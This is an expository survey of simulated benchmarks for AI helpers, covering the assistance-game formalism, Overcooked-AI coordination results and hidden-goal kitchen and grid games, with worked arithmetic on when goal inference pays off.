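# Simulated environments for testing whether AI agents can help people

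## What an environment needs in order to test helping

Researchers who build AI agents to help people usually train and test them in simulation first. These simulations include cartoon kitchens, furnished virtual homes, Minecraft worlds and rooms where a robot feeds or dresses a patient. In each, a program tracks the state (where every object and agent is), offers each agent a set of actions, and computes their effects. The main agent is the one whose goal the helper should serve. Either a human participant or a program called a simulated partner controls it. The helper is the AI agent under test, which is meant to make the main agent's task easier or faster.

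These environments look alike but test different abilities. In some, the helper must infer the main agent's goal from what the main agent does or says. In others, both agents know the goal from the start, and the difficulty is in coordinating, which means dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way. Every helper needs to coordinate, and this can be hard, but a helper can do it very well without being able to work out what a person wants. A high score is evidence that a helper can work this out only if uncertainty about the goal affected the result, and the formal model of helping gives a way to check that.

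### The assistance game

An assistance game is a two-player game with one shared reward, which depends on a goal that only the main agent knows at the start. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, set out an early version, the hidden-goal Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more general one. The definition in Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, has these parts:

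- a set of states S, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after a pair of actions;
- two action sets, one for the main agent and one for the helper;
- a set Θ of goal parameters θ, where θ may be anything that encodes the task, from the name of a dish to a block-by-block plan of a house;
- a distribution p(s₁, θ), from which each episode draws a starting state and a goal;
- a reward R(s, a_M, a_H; θ), which both players receive, where a_M is the main agent's action and a_H the helper's;
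- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The main agent follows a policy π_M(a | s, θ): it sees the state and the goal. The helper follows a policy π_H(a | history): it sees the states and both agents' actions so far, and never θ. A pair of policies earns the expected discounted sum of rewards,

J(π_M, π_H) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_M,t, a_H,t; θ) ],

with the average running over goals as well as over chance events. No term pays the helper for learning the goal. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the shared reward by itself gives the helper a reason to learn and the main agent a reason to teach.

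If the main agent's policy is fixed, as it is when a program plays the part, the main agent becomes part of the helper's environment and the helper is the only decision-maker. The helper's problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequence of decisions in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state. The unseen part is θ. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to Shah and colleagues in 2020. Fern and colleagues describe the same problem as a set of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, with identical states. In each episode the helper faces one of these problems but is not told which.

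The helper therefore keeps a probability b(θ) for every goal. When the main agent takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_M(a | s, θ),

so goals that made the action likely gain weight. This is goal inference in its plainest form. It depends heavily on π_M, because a helper with a bad model of how the main agent behaves will draw bad conclusions from good observations.

If the main agent can adapt too, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies also reduces to a POMDP, and that the helper needs only the current state and its belief about θ to act optimally. The main agent may now teach the helper by choosing a slower action that gives it more information. A person might do this, but a simulated partner that plans as if it were alone never does.

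If the helper is told the goal, there is no hidden variable. With a fixed main agent, the helper then faces an ordinary decision problem with nothing to infer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a pair controlled by one planner as a single "hive mind" choosing joint actions. Real pairs have no common planner, and two separately built agents may pick plans that are equally good but incompatible. Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which both players know the recipe, tests this coordination problem.

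A POMDP with a helper in it need not involve a hidden goal. Fern and colleagues discuss COACH, a system that prompted people with dementia through everyday tasks. Its designers modelled it as a POMDP, but the only goal was hand-washing, and the hidden variable was how responsive the person was. In a virtual home, closed cupboards hide objects from a helper that knows what to fetch. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) covers the case where the helper doesn't know the goal and neither the helper nor the person sees the whole world. An environment of that sort needs separate measurements for search and goal inference, since failure at either could explain a poor result.

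### A worked example

Suppose a person is about to set one of two tables, and the helper does not know which. The person would need 10 steps alone. The helper can start on one table immediately, or watch until the person's movements make the goal clear. The numbers here are invented but plausible, and they show when watching is worth the time. The last column gives the speedup, which is the number of steps the person takes alone divided by the number they take with the helper, minus one.

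| What the helper does | Steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0% |
| Helps with the correct table at once | 6 | 67% |
| Helps with the wrong table at once | 14 | −29% |
| Watches first, then helps correctly | 8 | 25% |

If the two tables are equally likely, acting at once takes 6 steps half the time and 14 the other half. The average is 10, the same number the person needs with no helper. Watching first takes 8, which saves 2 steps on average.

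If one table is the right one in 90% of episodes, a helper that always commits to it averages 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 14 = 6.8 steps, while the careful helper still takes 8. The two helpers do equally well when 6p + 14(1 − p) = 8, where p is the probability that the table is the right one, which gives p = 0.75. Above that probability, a helper that always chooses the same table does better than one that watches the person, even though the goal is still hidden.

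So a hidden goal is necessary for goal inference to matter, and it is not sufficient. The general formula shows what else has to hold. Write c for the steps with correct help, x for the steps with wrong help and w for the steps when the helper watches first. Watching pays only while the likelier goal has a probability below

(x − w) / (x − c).

With two goals, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so watching can be worthwhile only if the threshold is above 0.5. Either of two small changes to the example lowers the threshold to 0.5, which makes guessing at least as good as watching at any odds. The threshold falls to 2/4 if wrong help is merely useless (x = 10), and to 4/8 if the person's behaviour reveals the goal so late that the watching helper saves nothing (w = 10).

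The example is crude in that its helper can only commit or stand idle. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a game close to the watch-first case, in which the helper learns the true reward after a set time. Until then, the solution balances expected reward against the ability to pursue any of the possible goals later. A helper laying tables can also keep its options open by carrying plates towards the person, which is useful whichever table the plates are for.

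### Five properties to check

The example and the formal results behind it yield five conditions. An environment that fails one may still test something well, but it tests less than its description suggests.

1. Only the main agent knows the goal. This is a matter of reading what the helper receives as input, and many environments fail at this point by design. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, note that most earlier benchmarks for collaboration with people, Overcooked-AI among them, hand the goal to both agents.

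2. The prior leaves the goal open. A large number of possible goals does not guarantee this, since a thousand goals leave little to infer if one of them turns up in 95% of episodes. Entropy is the better measure. Fern and colleagues analyse games in which wrong help does no harm and the main agent accepts any help that suits its goal. They prove that a simple helper, which offers whatever is most likely to suit the goals not yet ruled out, makes on average no more wrong offers per episode than the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. The reason is that each refusal eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. Eight equally likely goals allow three wrong offers, a 50/50 choice allows one, and a 90/10 choice less than half of one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, deal with the matter directly: they filter their randomly generated gridworld episodes so that the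 goal stays ambiguous and the episode is long enough.

3. The main agent's behaviour or speech reveals the goal while help is still useful. Fern and colleagues construct games in which the main agent's actions carry practically no information until the end, when it is too late to use. They built these cases to prove how hard the general problem is and call them pathological, but a short household task can come close.

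How the helper interprets the person's actions also matters. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes. Both shapes need the first block, so it doesn't show which one the person wants. Once a second block is on top of the first, the next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. A person who wants A therefore places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person acts as if alone gives this move a probability of 1 under A and 1/2 under B, so its belief in A rises only from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b was below 1/3, the new belief is still below 1/2, so the robot builds B, and the person had no move that could have prevented this. A robot that expects the person to choose moves partly as signals avoids this mistake, because it interprets the side block as a signal for A.

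4. Wrong help costs something. In the doorman game of Fern and colleagues, a person walks through a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold, and the helper opens doors. Opening the wrong door costs the person nothing compared with having no helper. The helper can also choose to do nothing, and it never does. Goal inference still decides which door it opens, so the game does test inference. It cannot test whether a helper knows when to hold back. Zhang and colleagues describe what a cost adds: late inference leaves little to help with, and an early wrong guess brings a penalty when the helper has to change course. The kitchen and grid games with hidden goals are built around this conflict between watching and helping.

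5. Different kinds of help need different amounts of goal knowledge. Laidlaw and colleagues made this a design aim for their Minecraft building game, where digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the planned house and adding the final decorations takes specific knowledge. In the household environment of Puig and colleagues, a helper that has inferred the need for plates but not the table can hand the plates over. Graded help of this kind makes it possible to see whether a helper's actions follow its confidence. It also has a drawback. A helper that only ever digs foundations will save the main agent some work and will have inferred almost nothing.

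### Three comparison runs

Some of these properties are clear from an environment's rules, but others show up only in results. Three extra runs reveal most of those.

The main-agent-alone baseline is how well the main agent does the task without a helper. Leaving it out makes the helper look more useful than it is, because the main agent is usually competent and finishes much of the job regardless. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one helper with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The helper and a simulated partner together completed about 72% of the target house, but the partner alone completed about 71%, so the helper contributed essentially nothing. An agent trained with PPO can easily build a house in the same game when it is given the plan.

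In the known-goal control, the same helper receives the true goal. The gap between this run and the ordinary one measures how much goal uncertainty reduces performance. If the gap is close to zero, either the goal was easy to infer or it hardly mattered. If both runs go badly, the problem lies in planning or coordination. These conclusions depend on using the same helper in both runs, which some published comparisons do not do. The known-goal helper of Puig and colleagues reaches a speedup of 1.29, which means that the pair needs less than half the time. But it uses a different planner from their main method, so the gap between the two reflects both the planner and knowledge of the goal.

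The random-goal control gives the helper a goal drawn at random, to measure how useful help is without inference. Zhang and colleagues report a speedup of 0.0% for it in their gridworld and −2.2% in a simulated household. These figures do not establish that wrong help does little harm. In the worked example, a random guess between two equally likely tables also saves zero steps on average, because a right guess saves the four steps that a wrong guess adds. A speedup of zero can also mean that the helper did nothing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash score 0.0% in the same gridworld, and Zhang and colleagues explain that the models' goal predictions changed so often that the helper never picked up an object. A run with a deliberately wrong goal would measure how much wrong help slows the task.

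The doorman game shows how such runs work together. Compared with the main agent acting alone, a helper that opens doors at random would save 25% of the person's actions, and a helper that knows the goal would save 78%. Even the second helper cannot save every action, because the person always opens the first door. In the study with 12 participants, the two versions of the inferring helper saved 55% and 51%. Goal inference cannot take credit for all of that saving, since opening doors at random would already save 25%. The inferring helpers covered roughly half of the distance between random help and full knowledge of the goal.

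Fern and colleagues count the main agent's own actions, whereas speedup is based on the time until the task is done. A helper may spare a person many actions without finishing the task any sooner. Puig and colleagues average speedup across episodes, and because speedup is a ratio, this favours helpers that gamble. In the worked example, a helper that guesses at 50/50 odds saves no steps on average, yet its mean speedup is 19%, because a lucky episode adds 67 points and an unlucky one subtracts only 29. At 60/40 odds, the guessing helper has a higher mean speedup than the watching one (29% against 25%), even though it needs more steps on average (9.2 against 8).

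## Cooking together with a known recipe in Overcooked-AI

Overcooked-AI is a two-player cooking game in which both cooks know the recipe and share the score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, because existing environments had not been designed to make coordination difficult. It has since become one of the most popular tests of zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner never met in training.

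The kitchen is a small grid. At every step, each cook moves one square, stays still or interacts with the object in front of it, for instance to pick up an onion or put it on a counter. To make a soup, the cooks place three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. Onions and dishes never run out, and the goal is to deliver as many soups as possible in a fixed time, usually 400 steps. Most researchers use the same five kitchens.

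| Layout | The kitchen | Can one cook make soup alone? | Main difficulty for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room with one pot | Yes | Staying out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate rooms, one closer to the onions and one closer to the serving area | Yes | Giving each cook the work that is quick from that room |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow ring-shaped corridor | Yes | Going round in the same direction |
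| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes in one room, pots and serving area in the other | No | Passing everything over the counter |
| Counter Circuit | A larger ring around a long counter | Yes | Seeing that it is faster to pass onions over the counter than to carry them round |

The third column matters for any claim about helping, because in four of the five layouts a team can score points while the helper does nothing useful. For example, a cook in Counter Circuit can make and deliver soup alone by walking the whole circuit (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021), and each cook in Asymmetric Advantages has a complete kitchen (*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, 2023).

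### Training with a copy or with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent that learns by playing with other AI agents can also play with people. This had worked in competitive games, but they use a small example to show why cooperation might be different. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for the worst case expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent chooses a move worth 8 points if its partner does its part, and gets 1 when the partner does something else.

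For each kitchen they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and divided the recordings into two sets. On each set they trained an imitation model by behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the action a person takes in a given situation. They used one model to train helpers and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing. They then compared several helpers:

- a self-play agent, which had trained with a copy of itself;
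- an agent from population-based training, in which a group of agents train in pairs and altered copies of the best replace the worst;
- an agent that had trained with the first imitation model;
- the first imitation model itself;
- a reference agent that had trained with the human proxy, and so knew its test partner in advance.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the proxy, they scored far lower and struggled to match even the imitation model. The agent trained with a human model scored higher with the proxy than either of them and came closer to the reference agent. Most of the imitation models played about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. A study with real people also found an advantage for training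 with a human model, though a weaker one.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it stood waiting for its partner to deliver a soup from there while the partner was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually expected players to circle in a fixed direction for each part of the task, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with a human model kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect soup, but adapted to the person's route when carrying onions.

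Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner, in the two kitchens where the computation was feasible. It computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks and revised it after every step. It did badly with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner who moves optimally, and human play is much slower. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well, but one with the other imitation model got stuck in loops. A roughly correct model of people was enough for the learning agent but not for the planner.

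The simulated partner limits what any of these scores can show. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by learned human models with games played by people in three of the kitchens, and found that the models covered only part of what people do. The simulated partner also doesn't adapt, whereas people learn during a game how to get an awkward agent to perform. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the 2019 recordings and splits them 70/30 between training and testing, which leaves only three recorded games for testing in Forced Coordination.

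### What the cooks do not know

None of these failures came from a mistake about what the partner wanted. In the notation of the assistance game, the reward does not depend on θ, and the only unknown for the helper is π_M, the partner's policy. The reference agent can learn π_M too, so it faces an ordinary decision problem. The gap between this agent and the one trained with the other imitation model measures how much worse a helper does when its model of the partner's behaviour is wrong. The goal is known in every run of Overcooked-AI, so a separate known-goal control would add nothing.

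A serious objection to calling this mere coordination is that predicting a partner's next move requires working out what the partner intends from their behaviour, which looks very much like goal inference. If a cook walks towards the dishes, a good teammate concludes that the cook is about to serve the finished soup and goes to fetch onions.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built an agent that does exactly this kind of reasoning. They used their own Overcooked-like kitchens, with tomatoes, lettuce and knives. All the cooks know the recipe, which consists of subtasks such as bringing the tomato to the knife, but they cannot talk. In the method, called Bayesian Delegation, each agent keeps a probability for every allocation of cooks to subtasks. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four allocations: two in which they split the work and two in which they do the same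 subtask together. After each step the agent updates:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × ∏ P(actions at step t | state at step t, allocation).

The likelihood of each cook's action is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the action's expected future reward for the subtask and β sets how reliably the agent expects others to choose the best action. Before observing any actions, the agent gives more weight to allocations that the team can finish quickly. The agent then picks the most probable allocation and plans its own part in it. If that allocation gives both cooks the same subtask, the agent plans as though it controlled both cooks, then carries out only its own actions.

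This is the belief update from the assistance game, with the allocation in place of θ, so the objection is right that the inference is the same. The results also suggest that it matched human judgement fairly well. When 45 people watched short scenes and judged which subtask each cook was doing, their answers had a correlation of 0.78 with those of Bayesian Delegation, compared with 0.69 for a version that never updates its beliefs based on what the others do.

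The inference's contribution to the cooking is less clear. The table gives the average number of steps to finish a recipe across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe.

| Agent | Two copies | Three copies | Paired with each type of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Same method, fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Same method, uniform starting beliefs | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
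| Greedy (does its own quickest subtask) | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

When two copies of the agent cooked together, watching the partner saved about 2 steps and sensible starting beliefs saved about 15. Much of the benefit came from knowing which jobs a competent team would do next, which an agent can work out from the recipe and the cooks' positions. Watching mattered more with three cooks. It also mattered for salad in a kitchen with a full divider, where neither cook could do every job and the two had to settle on one of three orders for assembling the salad.

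### Subtasks, habits and rewards

If a single planner controlled both cooks, there would be no uncertainty about the partner's subtask, because the planner would assign it. But controlling both cooks would not reveal whether the person wanted soup or salad. Overcooked-AI contains only the first kind of uncertainty. A wrong guess about a subtask can waste time, duplicate work or block a corridor, but it cannot lead the helper to make a dish that nobody wanted.

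Central control of both cooks would also remove uncertainty about a partner's habits. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) introduced Albatross, an agent that estimates how rational its partner is while they play. The estimate is a number called the temperature, which is 0 for a partner that acts at random and rises as the partner chooses better actions more reliably. For example, when a soup is ready in Asymmetric Advantages and the partner has the shorter path to the serving area, Albatross at a temperature of 10 leaves the soup to the partner and fetches an onion for the next one. At 0, it gets a dish and serves the soup itself. The estimate settles within 20 to 30 steps. When paired with a model trained to imitate people, Albatross scored higher than all the methods it was compared with in every kitchen except Forced Coordination,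 and on average 37.6% higher than PECAN, an earlier method. Albatross did not learn what its partner wanted, since the reward was fixed.

Some work on Overcooked-AI gives partners private preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* trains helpers with Hidden-Utility Self-Play, in which partners receive invented bonuses or penalties for events such as picking up an onion. The tests of Albatross include scripted partners that put onions or dishes all over the kitchen. Such a partner has something close to a hidden goal, but the score is still the number of soups, and the helper does well by working around the partner's preferences. In an assistance game, the helper would have to find out whether the person wanted onions all over the kitchen.

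### How much of the difficulty is coordination

Carroll and colleagues doubted that agents trained with an imitation model do better simply because the model's erratic play takes them into more varied situations, whether or not the model resembles people. One reason was that population-based training should also make agents more robust, but it did not solve the problem. They did allow that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance.

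*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this idea, starting with a guessing game that separates failures caused by unfamiliar states from failures caused by conflicting conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. They don't need to agree on a convention, because whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, whichever button Alice chose. Agents that learned in pairs still failed with strangers, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob who had trained with a random Alice scored perfectly with every partner.

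To look for the same problem in Overcooked-AI, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play, then compared how each agent scored when paired with its own copy (self-play) and with the other agents (cross-play). They then trained ten more agents from different starting states. They let these agents play in all possible pairs, saved every tenth state, and started the next round of training episodes from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated this ten times. Each agent still trained only with its own copy, so different agents couldn't develop a convention together, and the total amount of training stayed the same.

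| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

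In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents worked almost as well with new partners as with their own copies. This fits the finding of *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) that partners' styles of play differ little in these two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, varied starting states closed 87% of the gap between performance with copies and with new partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners come mostly from unfamiliar states and that Overcooked-AI is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

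That verdict holds for three of the five kitchens but is slightly overstated for the other two. In Counter Circuit, 42% of the gap remained. In Coordination Ring, where clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good and a pair has to settle on one, 60% remained, or about three and a half soups. The saved states also came from games among the same ten agents that later played together, which is a favourable case. A person who leaves plates on several counters may create states that none of those games contained. Gessler and colleagues found that even in Cramped Room, the agents in the public demonstration of Overcooked-AI stopped making progress when people did this. Their new environment adds kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe.

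Carroll and colleagues had also proposed training a single agent to work in arbitrary kitchens, hoping that it would need more general ways of coordinating. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this. Agents train for about 400 million steps in kitchens generated by a program, then play in the five standard kitchens, which they have never seen. The best agent scored 13.1 points on average, less than one soup per episode, and delivered at least two soups in 14.6% of episodes. An agent that had trained in the five test kitchens scored 216.8. Part of the problem was that roughly a quarter of the randomly generated training kitchens were impossible to solve.

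Those scores come from agents playing with copies of themselves, so unfamiliar partners did not cause the failure. The agents mostly couldn't cook in a new room. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues added unfamiliar partners, the best agent often did only slightly better than one that acted at random, but because the agents cooked so poorly, that result is little evidence about coordination. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark does not explicitly test reasoning about a partner's beliefs or intentions.

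### Counting handovers

A shared score also does not show who did the work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tried to measure teamwork directly. They describe each action by what must be true before it and what it changes. Two actions are interdependent if one cook's action makes true what the other cook's action requires, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The pair is constructive if the object ends up serving the goal rather than just moving back and forth. They tested agents from four training methods (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP) in Counter Circuit, where a cook can work alone, and Forced Coordination, where the cooks must work together. The results with human partners are below. "Ignored" is the share of possible handovers set up by the person that the agent did not take up.

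| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive handovers | Ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive handovers | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.87 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.10 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.55 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.34 | 7.06 | 37% |

The correlation between the number of constructive handovers and the score was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score reflects cooperation fairly well when a task requires it but poorly otherwise.

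The 0.81 is less informative than it looks, because the score and the number of handovers in Forced Coordination are very nearly the same measurement. Every soup needs three onions and a dish from the other room, so there are four handovers per 20 points. COLE's 56.87 points equal 2.84 soups, and four times 2.84 is almost exactly the 11.37 handovers in the table. The other three agents fit the same rule to within 2%.

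In Counter Circuit the measure adds information, but more handovers are not always better. With a learned human model as partner, HSP earned 160 points with 4.5 constructive handovers, while COLE earned 100 with 7.5. Biswas and colleagues also retrained three of the methods with a bonus for constructive handovers. The agents made more of them, but the number of soups hardly changed. Biswas and colleagues see this as good news because the agents cooperated more without making fewer soups, but the extra cooperation didn't produce more soups either. The "ignored" column can also mislead, because an onion on the counter counts as an offer even if the person only wanted to free their hands.

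Their test with a scripted partner avoids most of these doubts. In Counter Circuit, the script put onions on the counter for the other cook to pick up, cook and serve, the efficient strategy Carroll and colleagues intended for this kitchen. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and MEP ignored 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them, and their teams delivered no soup, although one cook can make it alone in this kitchen.

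## Kitchen and grid games with a hidden goal

To test goal inference, Overcooked-AI would need several possible orders and a score that depends on an order only the main agent knows. Researchers have built a number of similar small games. In some, the helper has to infer what the main agent wants. In others, something else is hidden, such as the meaning of a signal or a partner's habits.

### Soup or a sandwich

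The simplest of these kitchens appears in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018). It consists only of a count of the ingredients prepared so far, with no floor plan. Each turn, a person and a robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both receive 1 point if they make the dish the person wants, and 0 otherwise. The person, played by a program in the main experiments, wants either a sandwich (1 meat, 2 bread) or tomato soup (1 meat, 1 bread, 2 tomatoes). The robot initially assigns each dish a 50% probability, and the person cannot tell it directly which one they want.

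Both dishes need meat, so the robot prepares meat first. Suppose the person chooses her first ingredient as if she were cooking alone. If she wants soup, she is equally likely to begin with any of the three ingredients. If she wants a sandwich, she begins with meat or bread. Bayes' rule then gives the robot these beliefs:

| Her first ingredient | Probability if she wants soup | Probability if she wants a sandwich | Robot's new belief in soup |
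|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1/3 | 0 | 100% |
| Bread | 1/3 | 1/2 | 40% |
| Meat | 1/3 | 1/2 | 40% |

The robot can be sure which dish she is making only if she starts with tomatoes, which she does in one game out of six. If she starts with bread and the robot acts as if she is making the more likely dish, it is wrong in 40% of those games.

The best pair of policies avoids this. In the first turn, a person who wants soup always prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing, so the robot can infer from her waiting that she doesn't want soup. In the second turn, they finish the soup with one bread and one tomato, or the sandwich with two bread. Waiting would slow down a person cooking alone, but it doesn't delay the meal here, because the pair has four moves in two turns and a sandwich takes only three units.

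Finding such a solution used to be very slow. In the POMDP that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived, a planner has to consider every rule that assigns the person an action for each possible recipe. With two ingredients she has three actions, so there are 27 rules for three recipes and 729 for six. Malik and colleagues used the fact that the person knows the recipe to compute her best reply to the robot's plan directly, without considering every rule. For three recipes, this cut the computation time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. For four, the older method ran out of memory.

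In games with three ingredients, pairs that used the optimal solution always made the correct dish, while pairs in which the person acted as if alone failed up to half of the time. Malik and colleagues then tested people who make mistakes, in a version with four recipes, where a robot choosing at random would pick the right recipe 25% of the time. Pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the person taught the robot through her choices, even if she sometimes chose badly. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she chose perfectly and about 40% if she did not.

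These results can't all be attributed to goal inference, because a person who ignores the robot may also prepare the same unit as the robot, which is a coordination failure. A known-goal control with the same person would separate the effects of goal inference and coordination. It is also unclear how often real people teach in this way. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study, which they call very preliminary, and found some evidence that people do.

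### An order that only one cook can see

OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' newer version of the cooking game, puts private information back into a kitchen with walls and counters. Each order is a random combination of three ingredients, shown on an indicator in the kitchen. The cooks see only nearby squares, and some layouts are designed so that only one cook can read the indicator. Dishes that match the order earn points, and the designer can set a penalty for wrong ones.

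The team's goal is therefore hidden from one cook. But the goal is part of the game, not something that the cook who can see it wants. That cook's job is to communicate the goal, and the main difficulty is that two cooks who have never met may not understand each other's signals. Gessler and colleagues designed three types of layout, which differ in how the other cook can find out the recipe. In the first, pressing a button shows the recipe but lowers the score. In the second, there is no button, and the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct. In the third, called Demo Cook, the cook who can't see the recipe has to work it out from the ingredients the other cook puts in the pot.

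They trained ten agents with each of four methods. They had used two of these, ordinary self-play and self-play from varied starting states, in their study of the original game. Other-play shuffles the ingredients during training so that a pair can't settle on an arbitrary code. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a group of self-play agents and earlier versions of those agents. The table shows the average scores in the simpler layout of each type.

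| How the second cook learns the recipe | Self-play, with own copy | Self-play, new partner | Varied starts, new partner | Other-play, new partner | Fictitious co-play, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button that costs points | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Feedback after each delivery | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| The first cook's ingredients | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

A score below zero is worse than the pair would get by standing still. The self-play agents had developed private codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, the agents stopped working or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish.

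Demo Cook comes closest to goal inference, because the first cook's ordinary work reveals the recipe without any code. Varied starting states also helped most in this game, raising the score with new partners from 36 to 112, so unfamiliar states explain a good part of the failure here too. In the larger Demo Cook kitchen, they raised the score only from 40 to 60. A run with the indicator visible to both cooks would show how much of the remaining loss comes from the hidden recipe.

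*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* uses a method called hidden-utility self-play, which represents a partner's bias as invented bonuses and penalties hidden from the helper. The method first produces a varied pool of these partners, then trains one helper to adapt to all of them. In the notation of the assistance game, θ affects the partner's reward but not the helper's. The designer has to decide which events a partner can care about, which the paper lists as a limitation.

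### A goal that changes during play

In all of these kitchens the goal stays the same at least until the next delivery. *ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game in which the main agent's goal can change at any step. Blocks of three colours fill 10% of a 32 × 32 grid. One colour is the goal, and both agents gain or lose points whenever either of them collects a block. A new block of the same colour then appears elsewhere. The main agent always knows the goal colour, but in the asymmetric setting the helper has to infer it from what the main agent collects. At each step the goal has a 2.08% chance of switching to another colour, so it switches once every 48 steps on average.

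The rewards determine how confident a helper should be before it acts. If a block of the right colour earns G points and one of the wrong colour loses 1, the helper should collect a block when the probability p that its colour is right satisfies pG > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + G). Risukhin and colleagues tried three values of G. They trained the helper with IPPO, in which each agent learns separately with PPO, and paired it with a main agent they had already trained.

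| Right / wrong colour | Average for a random block | Confidence needed | What the trained helper did |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 / −1 | +0.67 | 20% | Collected every colour |
| +2 / −1 | 0 | 33% | Often collected the right colour, with some mistakes |
| +1 / −1 | −0.33 | 50% | Collected nothing |

With no information, each colour has a 33% chance of being the goal. In the first setting, that chance is high enough to make collecting any block worthwhile, so the helper gets a decent score without inferring the goal. In the last setting, a helper that hasn't yet learned to infer the goal from the main agent's behaviour loses points whenever it experiments, and it soon learns to avoid blocks. Each result in the table comes from a single training run, but the pattern is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

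Risukhin and colleagues also hand-coded a helper that heads for the nearest block of whatever colour the main agent collected last. It clearly outperformed every helper trained with IPPO. Its rule is a good one because, given the game's switching probabilities, the last colour collected is still the goal after k steps with a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × (31/32)^k, which stays above 50% for 43 steps. Inferring the goal in this game is therefore very easy, but the trained helpers failed to learn to do it.

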